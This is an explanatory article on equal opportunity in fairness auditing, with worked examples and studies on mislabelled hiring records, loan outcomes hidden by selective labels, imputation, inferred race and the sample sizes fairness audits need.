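Without a fairness rule, the model with 40 errors has the fewest. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects the disadvantaged group's qualified applicants must also reject the advantaged group's, which adds 200 errors. The perfect classifier then has the fewest errors of any classifier that satisfies the rule, even though the training data doesn't show which labels are wrong.

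Blum and Stangl prove a more general version. They assume that the best possible classifier has the same probability, η, of being wrong about each person. This probability, called label noise, measures how poorly the available facts predict who is qualified, and it is separate from the assessors' mistakes. Some people may be missing from the disadvantaged group's records, leaving only a share β₁ of the qualified and β₀ of the unqualified. Assessors may also mislabel a share ν of the qualified people who remain.

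If r is the disadvantaged group's share of all applicants before anyone goes missing, training under equal opportunity finds the truly best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier makes fewer apparent errors than rejecting everyone would, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. In both, the part before the plus sign comes from the advantaged group's sound records and the rest comes from the disadvantaged group's faulty ones. The method works when there is enough sound data to outweigh the faulty data.

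Both inequalities hold for any amount of missing data and any mislabelling rate below 100% if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of applicants and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. They also hold if the group is at most a quarter of applicants and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time. For groups of equal size, there is no such guarantee unless perfect prediction is possible, but recovery can still work when the faults are moderate. If nobody is missing and assessors mislabel 30% of the qualified, for example, it works even if the best classifier is wrong up to about 41% of the time.

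The proof has three steps:

1. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the faulty records, because random mislabelling leaves its true positive rate unchanged.
2. Any other classifier that satisfies the rule can be adjusted, without adding apparent errors, until it differs from the best one in only one way. It either rejects some people whom the best classifier would accept, or accepts some whom the best classifier would reject, to the same extent in both groups.
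3. As that difference grows, the number of apparent errors changes in a straight line, ending at a classifier that rejects everyone or accepts everyone. The minimum must therefore be at one end of a line, and the two inequalities put it at the best classifier.

### How other methods compare

Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with equalised odds and with reweighting. Reweighting gives extra weight to the disadvantaged group's recorded positives until recorded positives make up the same share of both groups.

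| Method | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works under the conditions | Works under the conditions | Works under the conditions |
| Equalised odds | Works under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

Equalised odds can still work when people are missing from the records, because everyone who remains has the right label. Losing qualified people at random does not change either error rate.

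Reweighting works in the example with 60 mislabelled people. The records contain 40 positives and 160 negatives, so each positive gets a weight of 4. Among the 100 truly qualified applicants, the positive labels now have a total weight of 160 and the negative labels a total weight of 60.

But missing people and wrong labels can offset each other, so that the share of positives in the records looks correct. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and the disadvantaged group has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified members. If 200 of the unqualified are missing from the records and assessors mislabelled 50 of the qualified, the records show 50 positives among 200 people. This matches the true rate of a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. Half of the qualified members still look unqualified, and if assessors had mislabelled slightly more of them, the model would reject all the group's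 qualified members.

Blum and Stangl left demographic parity out of their comparison because they considered it inadequate. They are right when people are missing from the records. If half of a group is qualified but half of its qualified people are missing, a perfect classifier accepts a third of those who remain, compared with half of the other group.

When the records only mislabel people, however, demographic parity can allow a perfect classifier. It does in the first example, because a perfect classifier there accepts half of each group regardless of the labels. Sharma and Deshpande derived the conditions under which training with demographic parity finds the best classifier, and if nobody is missing, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. If an employer is confident that the groups are equally qualified, comparing acceptance rates, which requires no labels, may therefore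 work just as well.

### When the groups differ

Training under equal opportunity can find the best classifier only if that classifier has the same true positive rate for both groups. Blum and Stangl ensure this by assuming that it accepts the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, which also makes the base rates equal. To defend equal base rates, they cite crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. An employer would need comparable evidence about applicants from a source other than the suspect hiring records.

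Suppose instead that the best classifier accepts 50% of one group and 30% of the other and is wrong 20% of the time in both. Its true positive rate is 80% in the first group, but in the other it is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

The best classifier now violates equal opportunity even on accurate records, so strictly enforcing the rule excludes it. A perfect classifier satisfies the rule because its true positive rate is 100% for every group.

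Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated this problem using data with qualified minority members missing. They enforced equalised odds, which, like equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates. When the best classifier accepted 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, the trained model made the same decision as that classifier for only 42% of minority members.

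Unequal accuracy causes the same trouble. If the best classifier accepts half of each group but is wrong about 10% of one group and 30% of the other, its true positive rates are 90% and 70%.

Sharma and Deshpande extended the theorem to a best classifier that is wrong more often about some people than others, provided it is right more than half the time about each person. They assume that this classifier has equal true positive rates if the groups have equal base rates and equal acceptance rates. In the 90% and 70% example, half of each group is qualified and the classifier accepts half of each, yet the true positive rates differ. Their extension therefore needs equal true positive rates as a separate condition.

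They state that condition explicitly in two other extensions. One covers a classifier that can leave uncertain cases to a person. The other covers employers who can use only a limited family of models, as long as small changes in the data would not change which model is best. They also study recurring faults, as might happen if each year's records inherit the previous year's mistakes, and find limits on how many rounds the method keeps working.

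As long as assessors overlook qualified people at random, a measured gap in true positive rates is a real gap, whatever the groups' base rates. This holds even when the best classifier is unattainable.

### When assessors overlook borderline candidates

The assumption that mislabelling is random is the one most likely to fail in hiring. A biased assessor may still recognise an outstanding candidate but use doubt as a reason to reject a borderline one. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting labels, separates errors that depend only on the true label from errors that also depend on a person's features.

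Suppose 50 of the 100 qualified people in the disadvantaged group are strong candidates and 50 are borderline. Assessors again mislabelled 30 of the 100, but this time 5 were strong and 25 were borderline, so 45 strong and 25 borderline candidates are recorded as qualified. The advantaged group has the same mix of candidates, but its records are accurate.

A perfect classifier would still pass, since it accepts every recorded positive. But a more realistic one might accept every strong candidate and 40% of borderline ones in both groups.

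| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group, on the records | Disadvantaged group, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment for both groups | 70% | 79% | 70% |
| After the employer equalises the recorded rates | 70% | 70% | 58% |

The classifier treats the groups identically, but it appears to favour the disadvantaged group by 9 points because the qualified people mislabelled in the records are mostly borderline candidates. An employer who adjusted the classifier to remove this apparent gap would accept only 16% of the disadvantaged group's borderline candidates. The system would then pass an equal opportunity audit but reject 42% of that group's qualified applicants, compared with 30% of the other group's.

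The same thing can happen with other measures of accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls it the "biased ruler effect". In one test on photographs of faces, as the researchers corrupted more labels, the measured accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

The direction of the error also matters. Suppose assessors judged the disadvantaged group correctly but marked 30 of the advantaged group's 100 unqualified applicants as qualified. A perfect classifier accepts only 100 of that group's 130 recorded positives, so its measured true positive rate is 77%, against 100% for the disadvantaged group. Its false positive rate is zero for both groups. Equal opportunity now rules out the perfect classifier, but a rule requiring only equal false positive rates would allow it. Liao and Naghizadeh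 also studied this kind of favouritism and found that which rules remain effective depends on the type of error.

An employer therefore needs to know how its assessors went wrong before it can rely on the theorem. To find out, it could have new assessors regrade a random sample of old applications without seeing names or earlier scores, though the new assessors may share some of the old prejudices.

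Deliberate corruption of the data is harder still to handle. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, considered an adversary who controls a share α of the training data. The loss of accuracy can grow in proportion to √α under equal opportunity, but only in proportion to α under demographic parity. When α is 1%, √α is 10%, so, ignoring constant factors, a little malicious data can do much more damage under equal opportunity than under demographic parity.

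### Experiments with altered labels

Researchers can test these ideas by treating the labels in an existing dataset as correct and then deliberately corrupting some of them. The most recent such experiment used university admissions data, where the labels are also human judgments. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores and lowered women's by varying amounts, trained models on the altered scores and selected the top 20% of applicants.

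When the average shift was 2.5 points in each direction, the models admitted almost no women, and the true quality of the class fell. The researchers had left gender out of the data, but a model could infer it almost perfectly from the text of the applications, and could still often do so after they removed names, pronouns and similar clues.

To remedy this, the researchers changed the models' inputs. Working with admissions staff, they listed 396 relevant measures, such as grades and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Models trained on these measures admitted the strongest and most gender-balanced classes at every level of bias. They did less well when the researchers tied the bias to a feature by rewarding applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The measures included those subjects, so the model learned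 to over-reward them, and the quality of the class declined as the bias grew.

Work by Isley and colleagues shows why the cause of a disparity matters, though it did not test equal opportunity. Amazon once built a recruiting tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that it learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that a tool could behave the same way with accurate labels if its data left out job-relevant facts related to gender. Blum and Stangl's theorem does not address the problem of missing facts.

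In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues measured how much harm random mislabelling does when there is no fairness rule. They relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered labels. The table shows the resulting gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points. The last column shows how well a model could predict a person's group from the other data.

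| Data | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | Guessing the group (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, by sex | 8 | 21 | 52 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 9 | 40 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Census employment data, by race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 |

Mislabelling does the most harm when the data identify each person's group, because the model can then learn a harsher standard for one group. When the groups are hard to tell apart, the false negatives tend to lower the true positive rate of both. Blum and Stangl's theorem applies to the first case, since they assume that each person's group is given to the classifier or can be inferred from its other inputs.

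Ceccon and colleagues also found that having few members of a group in the training data did little harm by itself. When 20% of the group's positives were mislabelled, leaving the group out of training sometimes produced a smaller gap than including it. Collecting more records from the same biased assessors may therefore not help.

Fairness methods vary in how well they handle mislabelled data. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested nine methods on four real datasets and one synthetic one, mislabelling up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positives. Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the data got worse, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer.

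Three methods were stable, meaning their results changed little as the labels got worse. Two were forms of reweighting, and the third, exponentiated gradient, enforced equalised odds during training. This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's model, in which equalised odds fails under mislabelling, because stability is a lower standard than finding the best classifier.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested how much data a model needs in practice, using a logistic regression with only seven parameters. They removed qualified minority members from the records and enforced equalised odds, which should correct this fault. With 300 training examples, the model agreed with the best classifier on 84% of people, averaged over all levels of missing data. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, a model trained without any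 fairness rule did better if no more than 20% of the qualified minority members were missing. Few employers have 30,000 assessed applicants for one kind of job, and a model that reads CVs has far more than seven parameters.

### What hiring audits measure

Most audits of hiring tools compare selection rates, the share of each group that a tool recommends. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit that compares these rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. American regulators use a similar test, the four-fifths rule. A tool may attract scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant.

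Auditors can calculate selection rates without knowing who was qualified, so biased labels cannot distort them. Ceccon and colleagues consider demographic parity especially relevant in employment for this reason. However, a difference in selection rates has more than one possible explanation.

The largest recent audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), illustrates both points. It covers 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and models recommended some of them based on how they played. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter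 of all applications from Black applicants.

These figures do not show whether the models were more likely to miss qualified Black applicants than qualified white applicants. By the identity in the first section, the overall rates are consistent with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% for both groups, if 57% of white and 45% of Black applicants were qualified. They are also consistent with a lower true positive rate for Black applicants, if the same share of each group was qualified. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct because they did not assess whether the games predict job performance.

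Pymetrics's training method shows how hard this would be. For each job, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. Some of the people in those profiles could presumably have done the job, so the training data labelled qualified people as negatives by design. An auditor could check whether a model recommends current employees of each race equally often, but that would measure equal opportunity only among people the employer had already hired. The result would apply to all qualified applicants only if the employer had overlooked qualified people at random.

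Some new audit tools report equal opportunity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures the difference in true positive rates, but its two real datasets are Adult and COMPAS, which record incomes and arrests. Its results show that the calculation works, and provide little evidence about how well hiring tools treat qualified applicants.

Another approach avoids labels by holding qualifications constant. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a typically Black or white name, and compare how many receive a callback. The same method can test software. A gap is strong evidence of discrimination, but equal callbacks don't establish equal opportunity, because real applicants from different groups may also differ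 in their schools, career breaks or wording, which a tool may misjudge.

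## Loan applicants whose outcomes are never seen

Hiring records can contain the wrong outcome for an applicant, but lending records often contain no outcome at all, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call outcomes recorded this way selective labels. Repayment is again the positive outcome, and getting a loan is good for the applicant.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. The bank can count the borrowers who repaid, but not the refused applicants who would have repaid, so it does not know the denominator of this rate.

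Outcomes can be missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The company rejected 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 loans. Of the borrowers, 44,723 repaid and 8,644 defaulted. The lender's error rates depend on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | True positive rate | False positive rate |
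|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5% |
| Half | 21% | 4.9% |
| Four fifths | 14% | 11% |
| All | 12% | 100% |

A single unknown number determines both columns, so a lender needs the same missing count to check equal opportunity as to check equalised odds.

### What a lender can still measure

Data on funded applicants alone does not help a bank audit its own decisions, because the bank accepted all of them and the true positive rate is therefore 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal opportunity gap among accepted applicants is always zero, however unfair the decisions were.

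The bank can still measure each group's approval rate and the share of funded applicants who default. These are useful figures, and they are related to the true positive rate:

true positive rate = approval rate × share of funded applicants who repay / base rate.

Suppose a bank approves 40% of each of two groups, and 90% of the people it funds in each group repay. If 60% of all applicants in one group would repay and 72% in the other, the true positive rates are 60% and 50%. The bank could not detect this 10-point gap from its records, because the base rates include the people it refused, and it never sees whether they would have repaid.

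### How imputation distorts the gap

A common response is imputation, which means using a model to predict how the refused applicants would have behaved. Credit analysts call this reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in the predictions affect the result:

measured rate = true rate × (real repayers / repayers counted).

They write the correction factor in brackets as κ = 1 − rε/φ, where r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people, and φ is the share of the group counted as repayers. Since rε is the overcount as a share of the whole group, κ is the real number of repayers divided by the number counted.

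Suppose each group has 100 repayers and the bank funds 60 of them.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Repayers counted after imputation | 75 | 90 |
| Correction factor | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 67% |

Each group has 40 refused applicants who would have repaid, but the model estimated 15 in group a and 30 in group b. As a result, the bank appears to favour group a by 13 percentage points, although it approves repayers in both groups at the same rate. If it approved more of group b to close this apparent gap, it would favour repayers in group b.

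Imputation can also hide a real gap. Suppose the bank funds 60 of 100 repayers in group a and 45 of 100 in group b. If imputation yields estimated totals of 80 repayers in group a and 60 in group b, the measured share of repayers funded is 75% in both. The crudest method, which treats every refused applicant as a defaulter, always gives 100% because it counts only funded applicants as repayers.

A model that picks out the wrong individuals still gives the correct true positive rates if it predicts the right number of repayers in each group. An auditor should therefore check whether the predictions are calibrated among refused applicants in each group, which is difficult without any of their outcomes.

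### Unfairness that remains after a correction

To check whether a new model would be fair, a bank can test it on past borrowers. The model would refuse some of them, so its true positive rate is no longer 100% by definition. But the bank approved these borrowers under an earlier policy, which may have been harsher on one group.

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied what happens when a bank equalises true positive rates on such data. Suppose each group has 50 repayers with high scores and 50 with middling scores. The old policy funded all the high scorers, but it funded 40 of the middling repayers in group a and only 10 in group b. The bank now sets thresholds so that the new model accepts 80% of the repayers funded under the old policy in each group.

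| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring repayers accepted | 100% | 96% |
| Middling repayers accepted | 55% | 0% |
| True positive rate among past borrowers | 72 of 90 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 77.5% | 48% |

The model passes the test but still leaves a gap of 29.5 points. Group b's past borrowers were mostly high scorers, so the bank could reach 80% of them with a much stricter threshold. Blum and Stangl's guarantee for missing data does not apply because it assumes qualified people are missing at random.

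Kallus and Zhou call the remaining gap "residual unfairness" and its cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". For a given pair of thresholds, each group's true positive rate changes when it is measured on all applicants instead of past borrowers, and the gap equals the difference between the two groups' changes. In the example, the rate falls by 2.5 points for group a and 32 points for group b. If the change is less favourable to group b at every threshold in some range, any correction that uses thresholds in that range will disadvantage group b.

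In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this happened when the bank equalised the rates among past borrowers at any level from 58% to 95%. The old policy had also treated the disadvantaged group more harshly.

The researchers found a similar pattern in records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was not carrying a weapon, treating innocence as the positive outcome. They then adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the estimated rate was still 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. When they enforced equalised odds instead, the rates ranged from 15% to 22%,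 a slightly smaller spread.

To estimate these city-wide figures, Kallus and Zhou corrected for race and police precinct, but they assumed that within each precinct and race, the other recorded facts, such as the reasons for suspicion, were as common among residents as among people whom police stopped. Police presumably stopped people partly because of those facts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

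### Reweighting past borrowers

Kallus and Zhou's remedy gives more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people the bank refused. In the example, the old policy funded a fifth of group b's middling repayers, so each funded one counts as five. Each funded middling repayer in group a counts as 1.25. The weighted totals are 100 repayers in each group, and the bank can set thresholds that equalise the rates among all applicants.

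To calculate the weights, the bank needs the applications of people it refused, and two assumptions must hold:

- People with the same recorded facts must be equally likely to repay whether or not the bank funded them. This fails if loan officers acted on something they did not record.
- Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of a loan. If the bank never funded anyone with a score below 600, it has no borrowers to stand in for them.

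Applicants' own choices can also break the first assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) points out that some people decline a bank's offer because a competitor has made them a better one.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, tested imputation under similar assumptions. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. They compared applicants from poorer regions with all other applicants. Because nobody knew whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults for every applicant, using patterns in the real data.

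For every type of model, testing only on funded applicants made the regional gap in average predicted risk look smaller than it was. It also made some models look more accurate than they were. Imputation allowed the researchers to reduce the gap while keeping similar accuracy across all applicants. However, their simulation made repayment depend only on recorded facts, so it could not show how well the method works when repayment also depends on unrecorded ones.

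### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is for the bank to lend to a random sample of all applicants, including those it would normally refuse, and see who repays. The bank can then estimate each group's base rate without making assumptions about the applicants it would have refused.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind. Among the applicants whom the company accepted in the usual way, the figure was 39%. The company had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. At 30%, the formula above gives a true positive rate of

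0.30 × 0.61 / 0.34 = 54%.

The same calculation for each group would test equal opportunity, provided that the random sample contained enough people from each.

About 530 more of these loans went bad than would have if Monedo had made the same number in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 in their profit calculations, so the extra defaults would have cost the company about $200,000 if it recovered nothing. A default can also damage the borrower's credit record.

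A much smaller experiment may be enough to find out whether there is a problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) simulated lenders that approved a fraction of the applicants they would otherwise have rejected. On three real datasets, approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to diagnose how badly selective data were affecting the model, at almost no cost. Accuracy as normally measured was highest when the lender approved none of them, but the quality of the rejections improved when it approved some. A lender that looked only at accuracy would therefore see no reason to run the experiment.

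### What imputation can and cannot recover

Kozodoi and colleagues also used Monedo's random sample to check imputation against real outcomes. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Labelling every refused applicant as a bad risk lowered the AUC to 0.668, and the researchers' own method, which labels only selected refused applicants, raised it to 0.817.

Imputation helped more with testing models than with training them. The researchers randomly drew an outcome for each refused applicant, using a probability from an existing credit score, then repeated the draws and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. They did not compare groups, so the result does not show that imputation would measure an equal opportunity gap as accurately.

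Imputing outcomes repeatedly can be riskier than doing so once. When a lender keeps retraining its model on imputed outcomes, the model learns partly from its own earlier guesses. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reports that Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that accuracy can rise under such retraining while the true positive rate collapses.

### Combining prediction with exploration

Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm, SELLF, that imputes missing outcomes and seeks better evidence about them. They start from a guarantee that the true gap stays within a chosen tolerance if the measured gap and the difference between the groups' relative counting errors are each below half that tolerance. These limits are stricter if the model greatly overcounts repayers in either group.

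The counting error is unknown for refused applicants, so SELLF estimates an upper limit for it by reweighting data on people accepted earlier. It then penalises a lending policy if the measured gap is too large, and also if the people the policy refuses differ too much from those already accepted. The second penalty favours approving some applicants with uncertain outcomes, because observing those outcomes makes the predictions more reliable.

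The researchers tested SELLF in a simulation where repayment raised a borrower's credit score by one step and default lowered it by one. The lender started with funds of 1,000 and broke even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying.

| Method | Average gap in true positive rates | Lender's average funds |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that see only accepted applicants | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
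| Fairness method that sees every outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an approval probability below 25% | 5 points | 1,326 |

The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 5 points rather than 3, but either figure is far below the gaps for the methods that use data only on accepted applicants. Those methods always measured a gap of zero in that data, so they behaved much like the method that optimised only for profit.

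SELLF's fairness reduced the lender's average gain over its starting funds to 246, compared with 625 under the profit-only policy. The final version of SELLF is closer to how a bank might operate, since it never lends to the least promising applicants. This breaks the assumption that everyone has some chance of a loan, yet it kept the gap at 5 points. The borrowers were simulated and followed simple rules, and a real bank would have to make risky loans for some time before it knew whether the method was working.

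### Reporting a range

An auditor who cannot run an experiment can report the range of rates consistent with the data. Without assumptions, this range is often too wide to be useful, as with LendingClub's 12% to 100%. If the auditor assumes that between half and four fifths of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the range narrows to between 14% and 21%. But the assumption is hard to defend, and groups whose ranges overlap are hard to compare.

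Rambachan and colleagues developed a way to calculate such bounds for several measures, including true and false positive rates. The auditor chooses a limit on how much more likely unfunded applicants are to default than funded ones with the same recorded facts. Other evidence, such as defaults on a person's other debts, can help set the limit.

They applied the method to 372,346 applications to Commonwealth Bank, about a third of which led to loans. If unfunded applicants were no riskier than similar funded ones, a credit score's AUC was 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, it was between 0.575 and 0.705.

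The researchers also compared applicants above and below the median income. The average squared error of the predictions was 0.136 for the higher-income group and 0.169 for the lower. This difference persisted unless the analysis allowed unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A regulator could debate whether a ratio that high is plausible. For AUC, the two groups' ranges overlapped almost completely even when this ratio was limited to 1.25, so the data could not show in which group the score ranked applicants more accurately.

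### When the lender does not know who is in each group

Equal opportunity also requires lenders to know each applicant's group, and many do not. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for mortgages on a person's home, where lenders must request race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor discrimination. Lenders may also ask for this information in a voluntary test of their own compliance. They have no record of race for most car loans, credit cards and personal loans.

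Auditors often estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods instead. If the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each true group, they make the gap look smaller:

measured gap = (p − q) × true gap.

Here p is the share of repayers labelled as group a who really belong to group a, and q is the share of those labelled as group b who really belong to group a. Suppose the true positive rates are 80% for group a and 60% for group b, p is 90% and q is 30%. The measured rates are then 78% and 66%, so a 20-point gap appears to be 12 points. Labelling mistakes of this kind cannot create a gap if the two groups' true positive rates are equal.

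Mistakes in labelling applicants' race can make the gap between groups look larger than it is if they are related to the lender's decisions. Suppose a lender funds 80% of 400 white repayers and 60% of 100 Black repayers. Of the Black repayers, 60 live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the lender funds half of them, and 40 live in mostly white neighbourhoods, where it funds three quarters. If the software labels those 40 as white, the measured rates are about 80% for white repayers and 50% for Black repayers, so the gap appears to be about 30 points when it is really 20.

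Corrections are also less reliable when the lender has to infer each applicant's group. A bank that set thresholds by estimated race would apply the wrong threshold to everyone whose race it had guessed wrong.

### An audit with both kinds of missing data

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) analysed 1,344,936 LendingClub loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The data contain neither race nor gender, so the study compares income groups. The data are also limited to people who received loans.

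The positive outcome in this study is default, which is bad for the borrower. The true positive rate is therefore the share of defaulters the model flags. Boddupalli trained one model on all the chosen facts about each loan, then removed income, and then the interest rate as well.

| Defaulters flagged | All facts | Without income | Without income or interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $50,000 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
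| $50,000 to $100,000 | 66.7% | 67.5% | 63.7% |
| Above $100,000 | 56.0% | 61.4% | 59.2% |
| Gap between lowest and highest | 16.9 points | 7.5 points | 3.6 points |

Removing income more than halved the gap. Much of the rest came from interest rates, which were lower for high-income borrowers, including those who later defaulted. The final model had a gap of 2.6 points on separate test data. Boddupalli attributes this mainly to loan size and whether the borrower had a mortgage, both of which are related to income.

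The study describes the interest-rate effect as bias inherited from the lender, but it could also reflect real differences in risk. The original model's predicted probabilities were about equally well calibrated for each income group. The COMPAS debate showed that a single threshold can produce such a gap when the spread of risk differs between groups.

If a lender used this model to refuse loans, the defaulters most likely to get a loan would be those with high incomes. Under this coding, the false positive rate is the chance of wrongly refusing someone who would repay, and Boddupalli does not report it. A model that flags low-income defaulters more often probably flags low-income repayers more often too.

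Routine data cleaning could remove more of the evidence. One common filter treats a recorded default as a mistake if a model gave it a very low probability. With a cut-off of 15%, a filter based on a simpler version of the model would have discarded 2.4% of high-income defaults and 0.4% of low-income ones, although these defaults were real.

All these figures describe defaulters who had passed LendingClub's checks. In 2012, the company rejected 86% of the applications in the *Hidden Tails* data. Many of the rejected applicants who would have defaulted probably had obvious warning signs, so a model might flag a larger share of defaulters if it were tested on all applicants. The income gap could then be wider or narrower, depending on how strictly LendingClub screened each income group.

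## Small groups: how many positive cases a check needs

A small group may have too few positive cases to check equal opportunity, even when every outcome is recorded correctly. Dropping the condition on false positives does not always make the check easier, because the true positive rate is often harder to measure than the false positive rate.

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 10,000 people. One group makes up 5% of them and has a base rate of 10%, which leaves 50 positives and 450 negatives. The classifier accepts 40 of the positives and 45 of the negatives, so the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. Another sample of the same size would give somewhat different figures. The usual 95% margin of error is

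1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases),

which comes to about 11 percentage points for the true positive rate and 3 for the false positive rate. The table repeats the calculation for the same 500 people with other base rates.

| Base rate | Positives | Negatives | Margin for a true positive rate of 80% | Margin for a false positive rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 450 | ±11 points | ±3 points |
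| 50% | 250 | 250 | ±5 points | ±4 points |
| 90% | 450 | 50 | ±4 points | ±8 points |

Equalised odds is never easier to check than equal opportunity, because it requires comparing false positive rates as well as true positive rates. But equal opportunity saves an auditor much work only when negatives are scarcer than positives, as in lending where nine applicants in ten would repay. When positives are rare, as with fraud or an uncommon disease, the true positive rate is the harder one to measure. An auditor who has enough positives to test equal opportunity can then report false positive rates with almost no extra work.

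The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so a precise estimate needs many of them. To estimate the 80% rate to within 3 percentage points, the auditor would need about 680 positives from the small group. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 137,000 people.

Detecting a gap takes fewer people than measuring it precisely, but still a lot. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) says that most work on audits overlooks such statistics, and gives formulas for the sample size needed for a good chance of detecting unfairness. Suppose the true positive rates are 80% in the large group and 70% in the small one, and both groups have a base rate of 10%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 170 positives from the small group, or 34,000 people in all.

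*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated a less extreme case, in which the smaller group made up 20% of the data and both groups had a base rate of 20%. The true positive rates were 95% and 90%. Estimating that 5-point gap to within one point, with a 95% chance of success, required at least 96,000 labelled examples.

### Why two groups can rarely match exactly

Woodworth and colleagues use an example to show a more basic difficulty. One group has two positives and another has three. The true positive rate in the sample can be 0, 1/2 or 1 for the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for the second. The two rates can match only if the classifier accepts all five positives or none.

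Even in larger groups, the number of positive cases in each limits which error rates they can share. With 50 positives in one group and 950 in the other, many shared rates are possible, because 950 is a multiple of 50. With 951 in the larger group, the only shared rates are 0 and 100%, because 50 and 951 have no common factor greater than 1. A rule that randomises some decisions can equalise the expected rates, but the actual decisions will still vary. Even if the rates match exactly in a sample, they almost certainly differ somewhat in the population.

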